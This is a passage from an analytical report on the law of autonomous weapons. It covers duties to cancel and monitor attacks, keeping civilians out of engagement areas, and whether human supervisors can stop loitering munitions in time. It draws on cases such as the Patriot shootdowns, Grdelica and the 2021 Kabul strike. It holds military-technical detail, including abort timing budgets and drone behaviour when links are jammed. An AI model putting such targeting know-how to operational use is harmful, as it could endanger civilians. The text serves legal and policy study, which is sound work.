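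The weapon itself might also detect a change. Germany has argued that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself where necessary, without a person having to do it. This helps only if the weapon can detect the change, which a radar seeker could not do in the farmland case.

Taken alone, the duty to cancel therefore gives attackers an incentive to buy fewer sensors and data links, because less will then become apparent to them. Whether the law removes this incentive depends largely on whether users also have a duty to monitor the attack.

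Some states derive a duty to monitor an attack from the duties to take constant care and to cancel, since an attacker must know what is happening to decide whether to call off the attack. The ICRC says attackers must collect up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack itself. It adds that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions. Its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, quoted by Bruun and colleagues, calls for "even greater caution" when distance or darkness prevents an attacker from seeing the target directly. But the same passage implies that attacking without a direct view of the target can be lawful.

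The ICRC wants weapons that let the user monitor the situation and intervene in time, but it does not conclude that every unwatched weapon is unlawful. In its view, a weapon that does not allow this must have an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it. These devices prevent a weapon from remaining dangerous after its mission, but they do not protect civilians who arrive while the mission is under way.

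Opponents reply that a general duty to watch could outlaw weapons that armed forces already use. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the AGM-129A, an air-launched cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At about 500 miles an hour, a full-range flight would take four hours, six times as long as the farmland search. If the law allows a four-hour gap between the last human decision and the explosion, it is hard to see why it should prohibit a 40-minute gap just because the weapon is autonomous.

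According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states also doubt that a human supervisor adds much when weapons fight at machine speed. These states point to automated air defences, where a machine may sometimes be better placed than a person to take precautions. They add that the law requires only what is feasible, and that an enemy who jams the data link may make supervision impossible.

The missile comparison refutes the claim that a person must be able to stop every weapon until impact, but it is less convincing when the user doesn't know where the weapon will strike. A check made four hours before a cruise missile arrives also gives almost no evidence of who will be passing when it hits. But the planner knows where it will strike, and so can study who lives nearby and choose a quiet hour. The user of the munition would have to do this for every place in 12 square kilometres where a radar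 vehicle might park. The comparison is therefore most convincing for weapons with a small engagement area, or in places with no civilians.

A user who isn't watching automatically breaks the law only under the strictest reading of constant care. The case for a breach is much stronger if the user had a working data link and someone available to monitor it, but nobody looked.

### Feasible with this weapon, or with another?

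If the munition has no data link, nobody can call it back once the car has stopped. If lawyers judge feasibility at that moment and for that weapon alone, the duty to do "everything feasible" requires nothing of the attacker. It can require something if they judge feasibility at activation, when the attacker could still have chosen another weapon. Boulanin and colleagues note that states relying on feasibility have not made clear which moment they mean.

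The ICRC takes the broader view that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or tactic. The law may require the attacker to use another available weapon if it would allow a person to intervene before the strike or the attacker to warn civilians. When the choice is between two autonomous weapons, the law may require the one that a user can quickly deactivate. A technical feature such as a self-deactivation device does not by itself meet the duty to take precautions.

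Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree. They write that an attacker may lawfully use an autonomous weapon only when no other readily available system could achieve the same military objectives with less civilian damage. This restriction is substantial, given that they reject a ban, and they call it the key to the controversy.

The ICRC gives particular weight to a person's ability to intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree, and instead compare the civilian harm expected from each weapon, taking into account the chance of success and the danger to the attacker's own forces. They argue that an autonomous weapon may sometimes be less harmful because it has better sensors or carries non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. In that case, insisting on human control would put civilians at greater risk.

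The two approaches often give the same answer when an attacker's loitering munition has both an autonomous mode and an operator-controlled mode. If the data link works and an operator is free, the attacker should use the controlled mode, unless doing so would reduce the chance of success or put the operator at significant risk. If the enemy is jamming the link, the attacker can't use the controlled mode but may have other options. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest first sending an unmanned aircraft to narrow down the enemy's location. The attacker must do this if it would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible. It is not feasible if the danger to the aircraft outweighs the benefit, or if the aircraft is needed for a more valuable mission.

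Sari applies a similar test to the choice between people and machines. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the weapon can, they must take part in the verification, other things being equal. But human involvement may take so long that the military advantage almost disappears, as it might with a mobile radar that transmits briefly and then moves. Sari would then allow the weapon to do all of the verification if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian cost.

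"Readily available" leaves a gap, because an army that has bought only weapons without data links has no better option. Sari cites Kimberley Trapp, who argues that states have a duty, in line with their resources, to develop the means of gathering information. At the Stockholm workshop, some experts similarly argued that states developing autonomous weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. Others saw fail-safes only as features for a commander to consider when choosing a weapon. In their view, using a weapon that nobody can stop can still be lawful in limited circumstances.

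### What governments agree on

States agree on several duties, though mostly in general terms. Bruun and colleagues find that states do not dispute that those who plan or decide on an attack with an autonomous weapon must take feasible precautions, and that states agree several people may share this responsibility. States also seem to agree that users need some knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to reasonably foresee and limit its effects. They do not require certainty. They accept that the law allows people to rely on machines for part of their legal duties, but disagree about how much.

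There is also some agreement on timing. An expert group drafts possible rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2020, its chair recorded that states considered human judgement valid only if it was reasonably close in time to the attack. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the dominant view is that the assessment must come closer to the use of force as the surroundings become less predictable and civilians more likely. By that standard, a 25-minute gap between assessment and attack might be acceptable in open sea but too long beside a busy road, though states have not agreed on a limit for either.

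Bruun and colleagues also report apparent agreement that an accident does not violate the law if nobody intended or foresaw it and the attacker took sufficient care. This could excuse a strike in which the weapon malfunctioned despite proper testing. The defence is weaker in the farmland case, because the munition worked as designed and cars are common on country roads.

More recent consultations have not settled these questions. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, met with government experts and scholars in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore between November 2024 and February 2025. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* lists six areas of agreement, including the importance of the law, the role of legal reviews of weapons and a desire for concrete measures. None of them establishes when an attack begins, and the paper includes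 long-standing disputes over how to interpret the law among the points of divergence.

Afina recommends working through specific scenarios, as do Bruun and colleagues. Bruun and colleagues want governments to vary the target, the surroundings and the weapon's capabilities, and state what the law requires of each person involved. In the farmland case, a government would have to decide whether its officers may launch a munition they cannot recall, and how much traffic on the road would change the answer.

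## Can civilians be kept out by limits set in advance?

Users can avoid much of this legal difficulty by activating an autonomous weapon only where no civilians are present and none will arrive while it is active. The weapon then needs no sensor to detect civilians, and its user needs no data link to protect them. This works where a force controls the ground or can see everyone who approaches, but a force can seldom do either where an enemy hides its radars.

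The ICRC wants a new treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations "where civilians or civilian objects are not present". The restriction is meant to solve the problem of weighing the harm from a strike whose place and time are unknown. If no civilians are in the engagement area or within blast range of its edge, the expected harm to civilians is zero wherever and whenever the weapon strikes.

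Taken literally, the wording would rule out the 12 square kilometres of farmland even if every family had left, because a farmhouse is a civilian object. It also leaves unclear how sure the user must be that no civilians will arrive. There is some chance of an arrival almost everywhere on land. The ICRC elsewhere asks users to allow only for "reasonably foreseeable" changes.

Few land battlefields would qualify, even on a generous reading. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, a UNIDIR report by Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, describes today's wars as increasingly urban. The restriction would also go further than existing law, which tolerates civilian harm that is not excessive. An army would have to keep its loitering munitions away from farmland where a crewed aircraft could lawfully bomb the same radar, and an enemy could shield its radars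 by parking them near villages. The best answer to this objection is that the aircraft's crew, unlike the munition's user, can look at what is beside the radar just before the strike.

### A short active period and a small area

In the arrival model described earlier, halving a 25-minute wait barely reduced the risk to bystanders. A time limit is much more useful if the user can also watch the approaches.

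If the user can see a belt of ground all round the engagement area, and there is nobody in the belt or the area, then nobody can reach the area before the fastest traveller could cross the belt. That time is the belt's width divided by the traveller's speed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would take six minutes to cross a belt 5 kilometres wide, and someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take an hour.

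The belt would have to be 33 kilometres wide to cover cars that could reach the engagement area during the munition's full 40 minutes. Together, the belt and the engagement area would span about 4,000 square kilometres, or one and a half times the size of Luxembourg. Limiting the active period to six minutes would reduce the area the user has to watch to about 160 square kilometres, but a radar crew could then escape attack by staying off the air for those six minutes.

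A smaller engagement area gives the user fewer roads and buildings to study and a shorter boundary to guard. A square area of 12 square kilometres has a boundary of about 14 kilometres, compared with 4 kilometres for a square area of one square kilometre. Fewer civilians also cross a smaller area and risk triggering the weapon themselves. However, a smaller area does not in itself make a particular strike safer, because a car parked beside the targeted radar is just as close to it.

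The ICRC would also limit the number of strikes. This would cap the harm if the user was wrong to think the area was empty of civilians, though it would not keep civilians out.

### Fences and guards

The most developed rules on physical exclusion come from the law on landmines. Amended Protocol II to the CCW (1996) requires a force that lays long-lasting anti-personnel mines to put them inside a marked perimeter. Soldiers must monitor the perimeter and protect it with a fence or other means "to ensure the effective exclusion of civilians". The markings must be visible to anyone about to enter. Before leaving, the force must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties.

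Unlike a time limit, a guarded fence can stop civilians from entering. It can work for months, and the guards don't need to predict who will come. But the guards have to stay, and the protocol excuses a force from these duties if enemy action has forced it out of the area. Civilians often start to move through an area or return to it at that point.

The protocol also lets a force omit the perimeter if its mines self-destruct. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. But 144 people would arrive in the first 30 days at the lowest rate in the earlier model, one every five hours.

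In 1997, most states abandoned this approach for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The ICRC presents the ban as a judgment that fencing, monitoring and time limits were insufficient. But the 1996 rules did not enter into force until December 1998, so states were reacting to decades in which armies had laid mines under weaker rules or none. That history is better evidence that armies fail to maintain perimeters than that maintained perimeters let civilians in.

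For an autonomous weapon, the fence would have to surround the whole engagement area plus a margin for blast and fragments. A force can do this around its own airfield or ammunition depot, but it can't put 14 kilometres of guarded fence around enemy farmland. A force with enough control of that land to fence it would have little need for a munition that searches for the radar.

### Warnings and exclusion zones

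Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. With an autonomous weapon, the warning has to cover everywhere the weapon might strike, since the user can't say which building it will strike or when. The warning also reaches the enemy, who can then move a target such as a radar vehicle out of the area.

Warnings clear an area only if people hear them, believe them and have somewhere to go. People who stay are still civilians, and the attacker must still take them into account. A warning may also send people onto the roads just as the weapon becomes active. In the arrival model, such a surge made civilian presence almost certain within minutes. A warning therefore helps most if the user waits until the movement is over and then checks the area again.

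At sea and in the air, states use published notices instead of fences to warn civilians away. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required states that stopped watching their mines to notify shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. It also required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, far less than the 30 days later allowed on land.

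An exclusion zone is a larger version of such a notice, a stretch of sea or airspace that a warring state tells others to avoid. It does not make everyone inside a target. A U.S. Naval Institute article on rules of engagement quotes the legal scholar D. P. O'Connell, who called the right of neutral ships to sail the high seas "one of the fundamentals of the law of war at sea" and said it is especially rigid in limited wars.

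Civilians may also ignore a notice. According to the same article, few airlines changed their routes over the Persian Gulf in the 1980s, despite US Navy notices about the danger. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People decided to fire, but an autonomous weapon whose user had relied on the notices to clear the airspace would have encountered the same traffic.

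The law at sea also differs in whom it protects. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea*, argues that military objectives are a broader category in naval war than on land, and that a navy may capture or destroy enemy commercial shipping. On that view, some civilian ships that stray into an engagement area are lawful targets. Neutral ships are generally protected, but a radar seeker may be unable to distinguish them from enemy commercial ships.

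### How does anyone know that an area is empty?

To estimate how many civilians are in an area, armed forces can watch it for days, consult population data or count mobile phones. The results describe the past, and the war makes some of them inaccurate sooner than others.

Watching daily movement shows when farmers go to the fields and which roads are busy. But, as in Mosul, it misses people indoors and gives no warning of an evacuation. A census counts people at their home address and is usually years old. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis list large-scale displacement among the effects of explosive weapons in populated areas, so bombing can itself make the census wrong by emptying one district and crowding another.

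Phone data can give a more recent estimate of who is in an area, and Israel's use of it in Gaza is the best-documented case. The strikes there were not by autonomous weapons, but the planners also needed to know who remained. A New York Times investigation of December 2024, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters*, describes a crude statistical model for predicting civilian harm. The model relied mainly on phone use across a whole neighbourhood, whereas in earlier campaigns the Israeli military had commonly relied on extensive surveillance of the building itself. The military sometimes struck several hours after it had last located the target, so a civilian count made when it located the target would have been several hours old by the time of the strike. The military told the newspaper that its methods had consistently followed the law.

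In Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, an intelligence source describes how software estimated the number of people in a house. If the army estimated that half a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. The source said the army did not then watch the houses to check. Abraham's sources are anonymous, but the two investigations agree that planners applied an estimate for an area to a single building.

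Such an estimate can be accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for every house in it, because families tend to leave together. If five of ten households leave, and each has ten people, the average falls to five people per house, but five houses are empty and the other five still hold ten people each. A house may hold 20 if relatives from elsewhere move in with those who stayed. Counting phones adds further errors, because someone with a flat battery or no network looks the same as someone who has left, and young children have no phones to count.

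These errors are especially serious for a rule that requires civilians to be absent, because the rule depends on establishing that nobody is there. Phone data can show that a district is still crowded, which is a good reason not to attack, but a low count is much weaker evidence that the district is empty.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy had trouble with one of its longest-range weapons of the 1980s even on the open sea, where the restriction seems easiest to satisfy because there are no cellars to hide people and ships show up on radar. The weapon was an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. It entered service on surface ships in 1982 and carried a 1,000-pound warhead, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. It flew towards the target's expected position by inertial navigation, then used a radar seeker to find a ship, which was not necessarily the one the crew intended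 to hit.

*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the missile's range as about 250 nautical miles. The U.S. Naval Institute's *OTH Targeting* (1985) gives its speed as about 500 knots, so a flight to full range took about half an hour. *OTH Targeting* adds that nobody could correct the missile's course during the flight.

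The missile's targeting information was already old at launch. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a naval history blog post that draws heavily on the analyst Norman Friedman, reports that the Navy cut the delay between sensor and firing ship from several hours to usually less than one. A warship moving at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after 30 minutes, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After 90 minutes, the area is nine times as large. The missile therefore had to fly a search pattern when it arrived, which reduced its useful range from about 450 nautical miles to 250.

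Neutral ships were moving through the same water. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders into a picture of all ocean traffic. Between reports, it projected each ship's position from its estimated course and speed. Planners then chose a route on which the missile was likely to detect the target and unlikely to detect a merchant ship. This limit, set in advance, protected merchant ships only as long as they went where the Navy expected.

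Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which 17 of 139 missiles hit their intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. About one in 17 of the missiles fired, and about one in ten of those that hit anything, hit a neutral ship. Naval Gazing does not give a source for these figures or state how much shipping the simulation included, so they illustrate the risk more than they measure it.

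GAO also reported at the time that tests and fleet exercises had found the Navy's targeting beyond the horizon "seriously limited", especially in identifying ships. In *OTH Targeting*, Commander Cuccias, a retired naval officer, asked whether the Navy would know if neutral ships were close to the target, and listed "other shipping shouldn't be there" among the typical evasive answers. The proposed remedy was to send an unmanned aircraft to search the area and identify the target by camera before launch, then to guide the missile in flight. Cuccias conceded that this would not work with 100 ships in the search area.

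The Submarine Review's *C2T of the Antiship Tomahawk Missile* similarly concludes that submarines without outside help in finding targets could apparently use the missile only at ranges under 50 miles. The article also cites the danger of hitting the wrong ship as a reason not to leave long-range shots to a submarine's captain.

The Navy withdrew the missile after the Cold War and converted the stock to attack targets on land. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the withdrawal to the difficulty of identifying and targeting distant ships, and to the distance a fast ship could cover during the missile's flight. The Soviet fleet that the missile was meant to sink had also ceased to be the main threat. The missile had little support inside the Navy either. Engel recounts in *The Politics of Naval Innovation* that carrier admirals had opposed it as a rival to their aircraft. These reasons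 probably mattered more than the risk to neutral shipping.

When the Navy returned to the idea, it was better able to keep the missile's information up to date. By then the Tomahawk had a two-way data link that let it receive new mission information in flight, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. The defence publisher Janes assesses that a US destroyer probably fired the new anti-ship version in combat for the first time in 2026, against Iran.

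### Where advance limits are enough

A guarded perimeter gives the strongest protection, as long as somebody switches the weapon off when the guards leave. In open desert, an aircraft may be able to watch a belt wide enough that nobody outside it could reach the area during the few minutes the weapon is active, but it could still miss a tent or a parked lorry that was there from the start. At sea, advance limits suit a gun that fires at incoming missiles a few kilometres from its ship. They suit a missile with a half-hour flight only where traffic is sparse and the user has tracked all of it, so a busy strait is closer to the farmland case.

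On populated land, limits set in advance reduce the number of civilians who enter after the weapon is activated, but can't guarantee that none will. Attackers have less control than defenders over the ground where their weapons will strike. A force defending its own base can fence the area, warn the neighbours and leave the weapon active for months, while a force searching for radars behind enemy lines can do little more than shorten the search and choose an area with few civilians.

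Limits that keep every civilian out of the area still don't protect combatants who surrender. If the radar's crew come out with their hands up 25 minutes into the search, the munition will still attack.

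## Can a human supervisor stop the weapon in time?

A person watching through the weapon's camera could spare both the surrendering crew and the family in the car, if the weapon still accepts orders after activation. The car must appear on the supervisor's screen, the supervisor must notice it, work out what it is and decide to stop the strike, and the order must reach the weapon before the last stopping point. With a working link, an attentive supervisor might manage all this in about nine seconds, but if an enemy jams the link, the supervisor can't intervene at all. In several well-documented failures, people had more than nine seconds and still missed or misread what was in front of them.

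### Nine seconds over farmland

Suppose the farmland munition has a camera, a satellite link and a supervisor, and the car pulls up beside the radar just as the dive begins. Al Jundi's *Israel unveils new version of the Harop suicide drone* puts the top speed of the Harop, a larger relative of the Mini Harpy, at 417 kilometres an hour, or 116 metres a second. A munition diving at that speed would take 12.2 seconds to reach the ground, assuming it starts from 1,000 metres and dives at 45 degrees.

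The weapon must start pulling out of its dive at least 2.4 seconds before it would hit. This assumes that it can accelerate at 2 g across its path, in which case it loses 200 metres of height before it levels off.

The nearest well-studied case to a supervisor's reaction is a driver braking for a surprise hazard. Marc Green's review *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (2000) puts that reaction time at about 1.5 seconds. A supervisor may take longer, because drivers are already looking at the road.

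| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The image reaches the screen | 0.7 | Assumed; the trip via a high-orbit satellite alone takes 0.24 |
| The supervisor notices and reacts | 1.5 | Published, for drivers |
| The supervisor understands and decides | 4.0 | Assumed |
| The order reaches the weapon | 0.5 | Assumed; again includes 0.24 for the satellite |
| The weapon pulls out of its dive | 2.4 | Calculated from the assumed 2 g turn |
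| Total | 9.1 | |
| Length of the dive | 12.2 | Calculated from the published speed and the assumed height and angle |

The supervisor has three seconds to spare. If the car stops more than three seconds into the dive, nobody can save the family.

A steeper dive leaves the supervisor less time. A vertical dive from the same height takes 8.6 seconds, and the munition would need the last 5.9 seconds to pull out. The remaining 2.7 seconds are too short for a supervisor to make a decision. If there is an empty field within reach, steering into it can be quicker than climbing away.

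Good supervision would still greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier arrival model, with two arrivals an hour, the chance that someone was near the target after 25 minutes was 26%. If a supervisor reliably caught everyone except those who arrived in the last 9.1 seconds, the chance would fall to 0.5%.

Time after the munition detects the radar helps the supervisor more than the 25 minutes of searching. Until then, nobody knows which farm to watch, and the camera may be pointing at another one. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade 600, advertises "multiple confirmatory orbits" before an attack, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). One orbit with an assumed radius of 500 metres would take 27 seconds at the Harop's top speed and would more than triple the time available. It would also give the radar's defenders longer to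 shoot the munition down.

### What an abort command does

Manufacturers present the abort command as a protection for civilians. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition that searches for up to nine hours under remote human supervision and "may be aborted if required". The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that after an abort, the operator can send the same Harop against another target during the rest of its flight. The Switchblade 600 has a similar "wave-off" function, which AeroVironment says an operator can use at any time if non-combatants appear near the target.

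This matters because, if an abort destroyed the munition, a hesitant operator would have to sacrifice it to avoid a possible mistake. But "at any time" is a sales claim. Janes quotes IAI's promise that Mini Harpy operators have "control up to the last moment", which can't be literally true of a weapon that needs seconds to change course.

Manufacturers publish much less about what happens when the link fails. The Harop brochure advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation, which keeps the munition on course but does not protect the supervisor's connection. It does not state whether a Harop that has lost its control link circles, destroys itself or completes its attack. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*, encrypted data links help to preserve control under electronic attack, but this makes losing the link less likely, not impossible.

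The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. They could still strike a target that an operator had already chosen. If that target were a radar, the rule would protect a passing lorry that the weapon might otherwise select, but not a family who stopped beside the radar after the link went down.

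The Harpy needs no link to attack, but Bode and Watts report that it can abandon its dive and resume circling if the radar stops transmitting. The radar's crew can therefore save themselves, and incidentally the family, by switching the radar off in time, but the family has no way to stop the attack.

### Watching for hours

The time budget holds only if the supervisor is looking at the right part of the screen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it took a double step instead of a single one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each later half-hour. The farmland munition can search for 40 minutes, which extends into the second half-hour, when Mackworth's participants were already missing more.

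Even a supervisor who missed 28% of arrivals would cut the risk in the arrival model from 26% to about 7%. Real supervisors could do better than Mackworth's watchers, because a car is easier to spot than a double step. They could also do worse, because they have other work to do.

People who trust a machine miss many more of its failures when they have other work to do. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it varied. Participants whose only task was to watch the engines caught nearly all of the failures.

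A supervisor is least likely to catch a weapon's mistake when the weapon is almost always right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns that users who trust an AI system too much become less able to control it. Occasional false targets could keep supervisors alert, but an army may be reluctant to use them with live weapons.

The burden on a supervisor grows with the number of weapons. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel, who each monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. Performance also suffered once people were busy for more than about 70% of the time.

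The figure of twelve missiles per person may be too high for this purpose, because the task mostly involved assigning missiles to targets, not studying video for civilians. In the farmland budget, noticing and deciding take 5.5 seconds for a single dive. If two munitions dive together, a supervisor who handles them one after the other runs out of time for the second. The Harop's controls reflect this limit, since the operator selects one munition to search and attack and only monitors the others. This arrangement works only if the other munitions don't attack until the operator selects them.

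### The Patriot crews of 2003

The best-studied failure of supervision in combat involved friendly aircraft rather than civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

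The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not detect. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, more than six times the time available in the farmland case. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

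The crew fired because they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and covered little about recognising false alarms. They also knew less than they should have, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had only a radio relay to a neighbouring battery. Having a minute to decide was of little use because they had no second source of information and had learned not to look for one.

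Commanders then tried to add a second check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In Hawley's account, this check failed when radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries under that headquarters were in automatic mode, the order amounted to permission to fire. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor's seeker detected the F-18 instead.

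An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft, and a supervisor who doesn't know that anything is wrong has no reason to abort.

Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in this interpretation. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that both were poorly suited to the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

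Patriot's record looks worse per engagement than per sortie. Two of its 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, but that is only about one such error for every 20,000 coalition sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The same problem arises when a munition searches farmland for one radar among hundreds of civilian vehicles.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. No more ballistic missiles came after the change. Hawley does not oppose all automatic fire, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm people who insisted on approving each shot. The recommended remedy is longer training on hard cases, so that crews learn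 when to doubt the machine. Hawley found that the Army had only partly provided this training by 2017.

### Grdelica, 12 April 1999

During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train arrived while the first bomb was in flight. The bomb hit the train, and the crew then dropped a second bomb, which also hit it.

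A committee reviewed the attack for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the pilot had been staring at the aim point on a five-inch screen and saw the train with less than a second to go. A German researcher, Ekkehard Wenz, argued that NATO's video made events look faster than they were. The committee concluded that even on Wenz's figures, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

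On those figures, the crew might just have been able to steer the first bomb aside. Noticing and deciding take 5.5 seconds in the farmland budget, which would leave one or two seconds for steering. This assumes the crew noticed the train as soon as it appeared, but they were concentrating on the bridge. They were also flying a fast aircraft over hostile territory, a distraction that a supervisor on the ground would not have.

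The second bomb is harder to excuse. The crew now knew that a train was on the bridge, and the aircraft had time to circle back. According to Clark, the pilot still wanted to complete the mission and aimed at the far end of the bridge, away from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud kept him from seeing that the train had slid forward. The committee was divided over whether this was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. It put the deaths at ten or more, while Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20.

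The same committee described a much slower failure that happened two days later. Near Djakovica, in Kosovo, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles that turned out to include a refugee convoy, killing about 70 to 75 people. Someone raised doubts about the target at about 12:40, an aircraft may have dropped bombs as late as 12:45, and the order to suspend attacks appears to have come at around 13:00. The farmland budget's four seconds for a decision apply only if the supervisor may stop the strike without asking anyone. If the question has to go up the chain of command, the decision can take a hundred times as long as the dive.

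### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed at least 182 people, American forces followed a white Toyota Corolla that they believed was carrying explosives for another attack. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and the supposed explosives were water containers. A Hellfire missile hit the car outside his family's home and killed ten civilians, including seven children.

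The CIA warned the US military that children might be present at the site of a drone strike in Kabul, but the warning came too late. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand for CNN, reports that the agency alerted the military just after the launch and seconds before impact. Its three sources are anonymous, and The Jerusalem Post's *CIA warned US military of children's presence as drone strike hit Kabul* notes that the exact time of the warning is unclear. The New York Times later obtained parts of the military's investigation. In a summary of its findings, Common Dreams reports that the newspaper confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The evidence that the CIA saw children is therefore stronger than the evidence for when its warning reached anyone who could have diverted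 the missile.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, counted the failure to notice a child just before the US drone strike in Kabul among the errors, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Said told reporters that the child was visible in the military's video about two minutes before the launch, but was easy to miss in real time.

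Two minutes would have been enough time to stop the strike, but the analysts missed the child after they had already decided what the car was. They read the careful loading of a package as a sign of explosives and the driver's winding route as an attempt to avoid surveillance. A supervisor who inherits a target from an autonomous weapon starts with a similar handicap, because the weapon has already classified it as a radar or a tank.

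The Kabul strike also shows that extra observers help only if they can reach the person at the controls. The CIA drone was outside the military's command, so the CIA's warning had to pass through more steps to reach that person.

### When the enemy jams the link

Armies often want autonomy for situations where supervision is hardest. Boulanin and colleagues list the ability to work where communications are denied among the main features of autonomous weapons. If operators could rely on their link to the weapon, there would be much less reason to let it choose its own target.

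This is a practical problem on a very large scale in Ukraine, where pilots use live video to fly small attack drones, known as first-person-view drones. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimates that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jamming is one of the main causes.

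Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that software that takes over near the target can raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Neither range comes from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to adopt the software.

With most of these drones, the pilot still chooses the target and the software only follows it through the final approach, so they are not autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. But if the link drops, nobody can call off the strike. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre. At two arrivals an hour, there is about a 2% chance that someone reaches the target during that time. This is four times the risk that remains with an ideal supervisor in the farmland case, but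 far below the 26% risk after a 25-minute unsupervised search.

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, gave a rare public account of what armed drones do when they lose their signal after its drones attacked Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. It said that pilots flew the drones remotely, but that when some lost their signal, software kept them on their planned routes and the warhead triggered automatically at the designated target. Programming the drones to continue put few civilians at risk at a military airfield, but it would be much more dangerous beside a public road.

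Some forces have kept the link instead. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Radio jamming can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. However, the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and typically limits the drone to a few tens of kilometres at most. It can't replace the radio link of a Harop, whose advertised range is 1,000 kilometres.

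### Supervision as a condition of use

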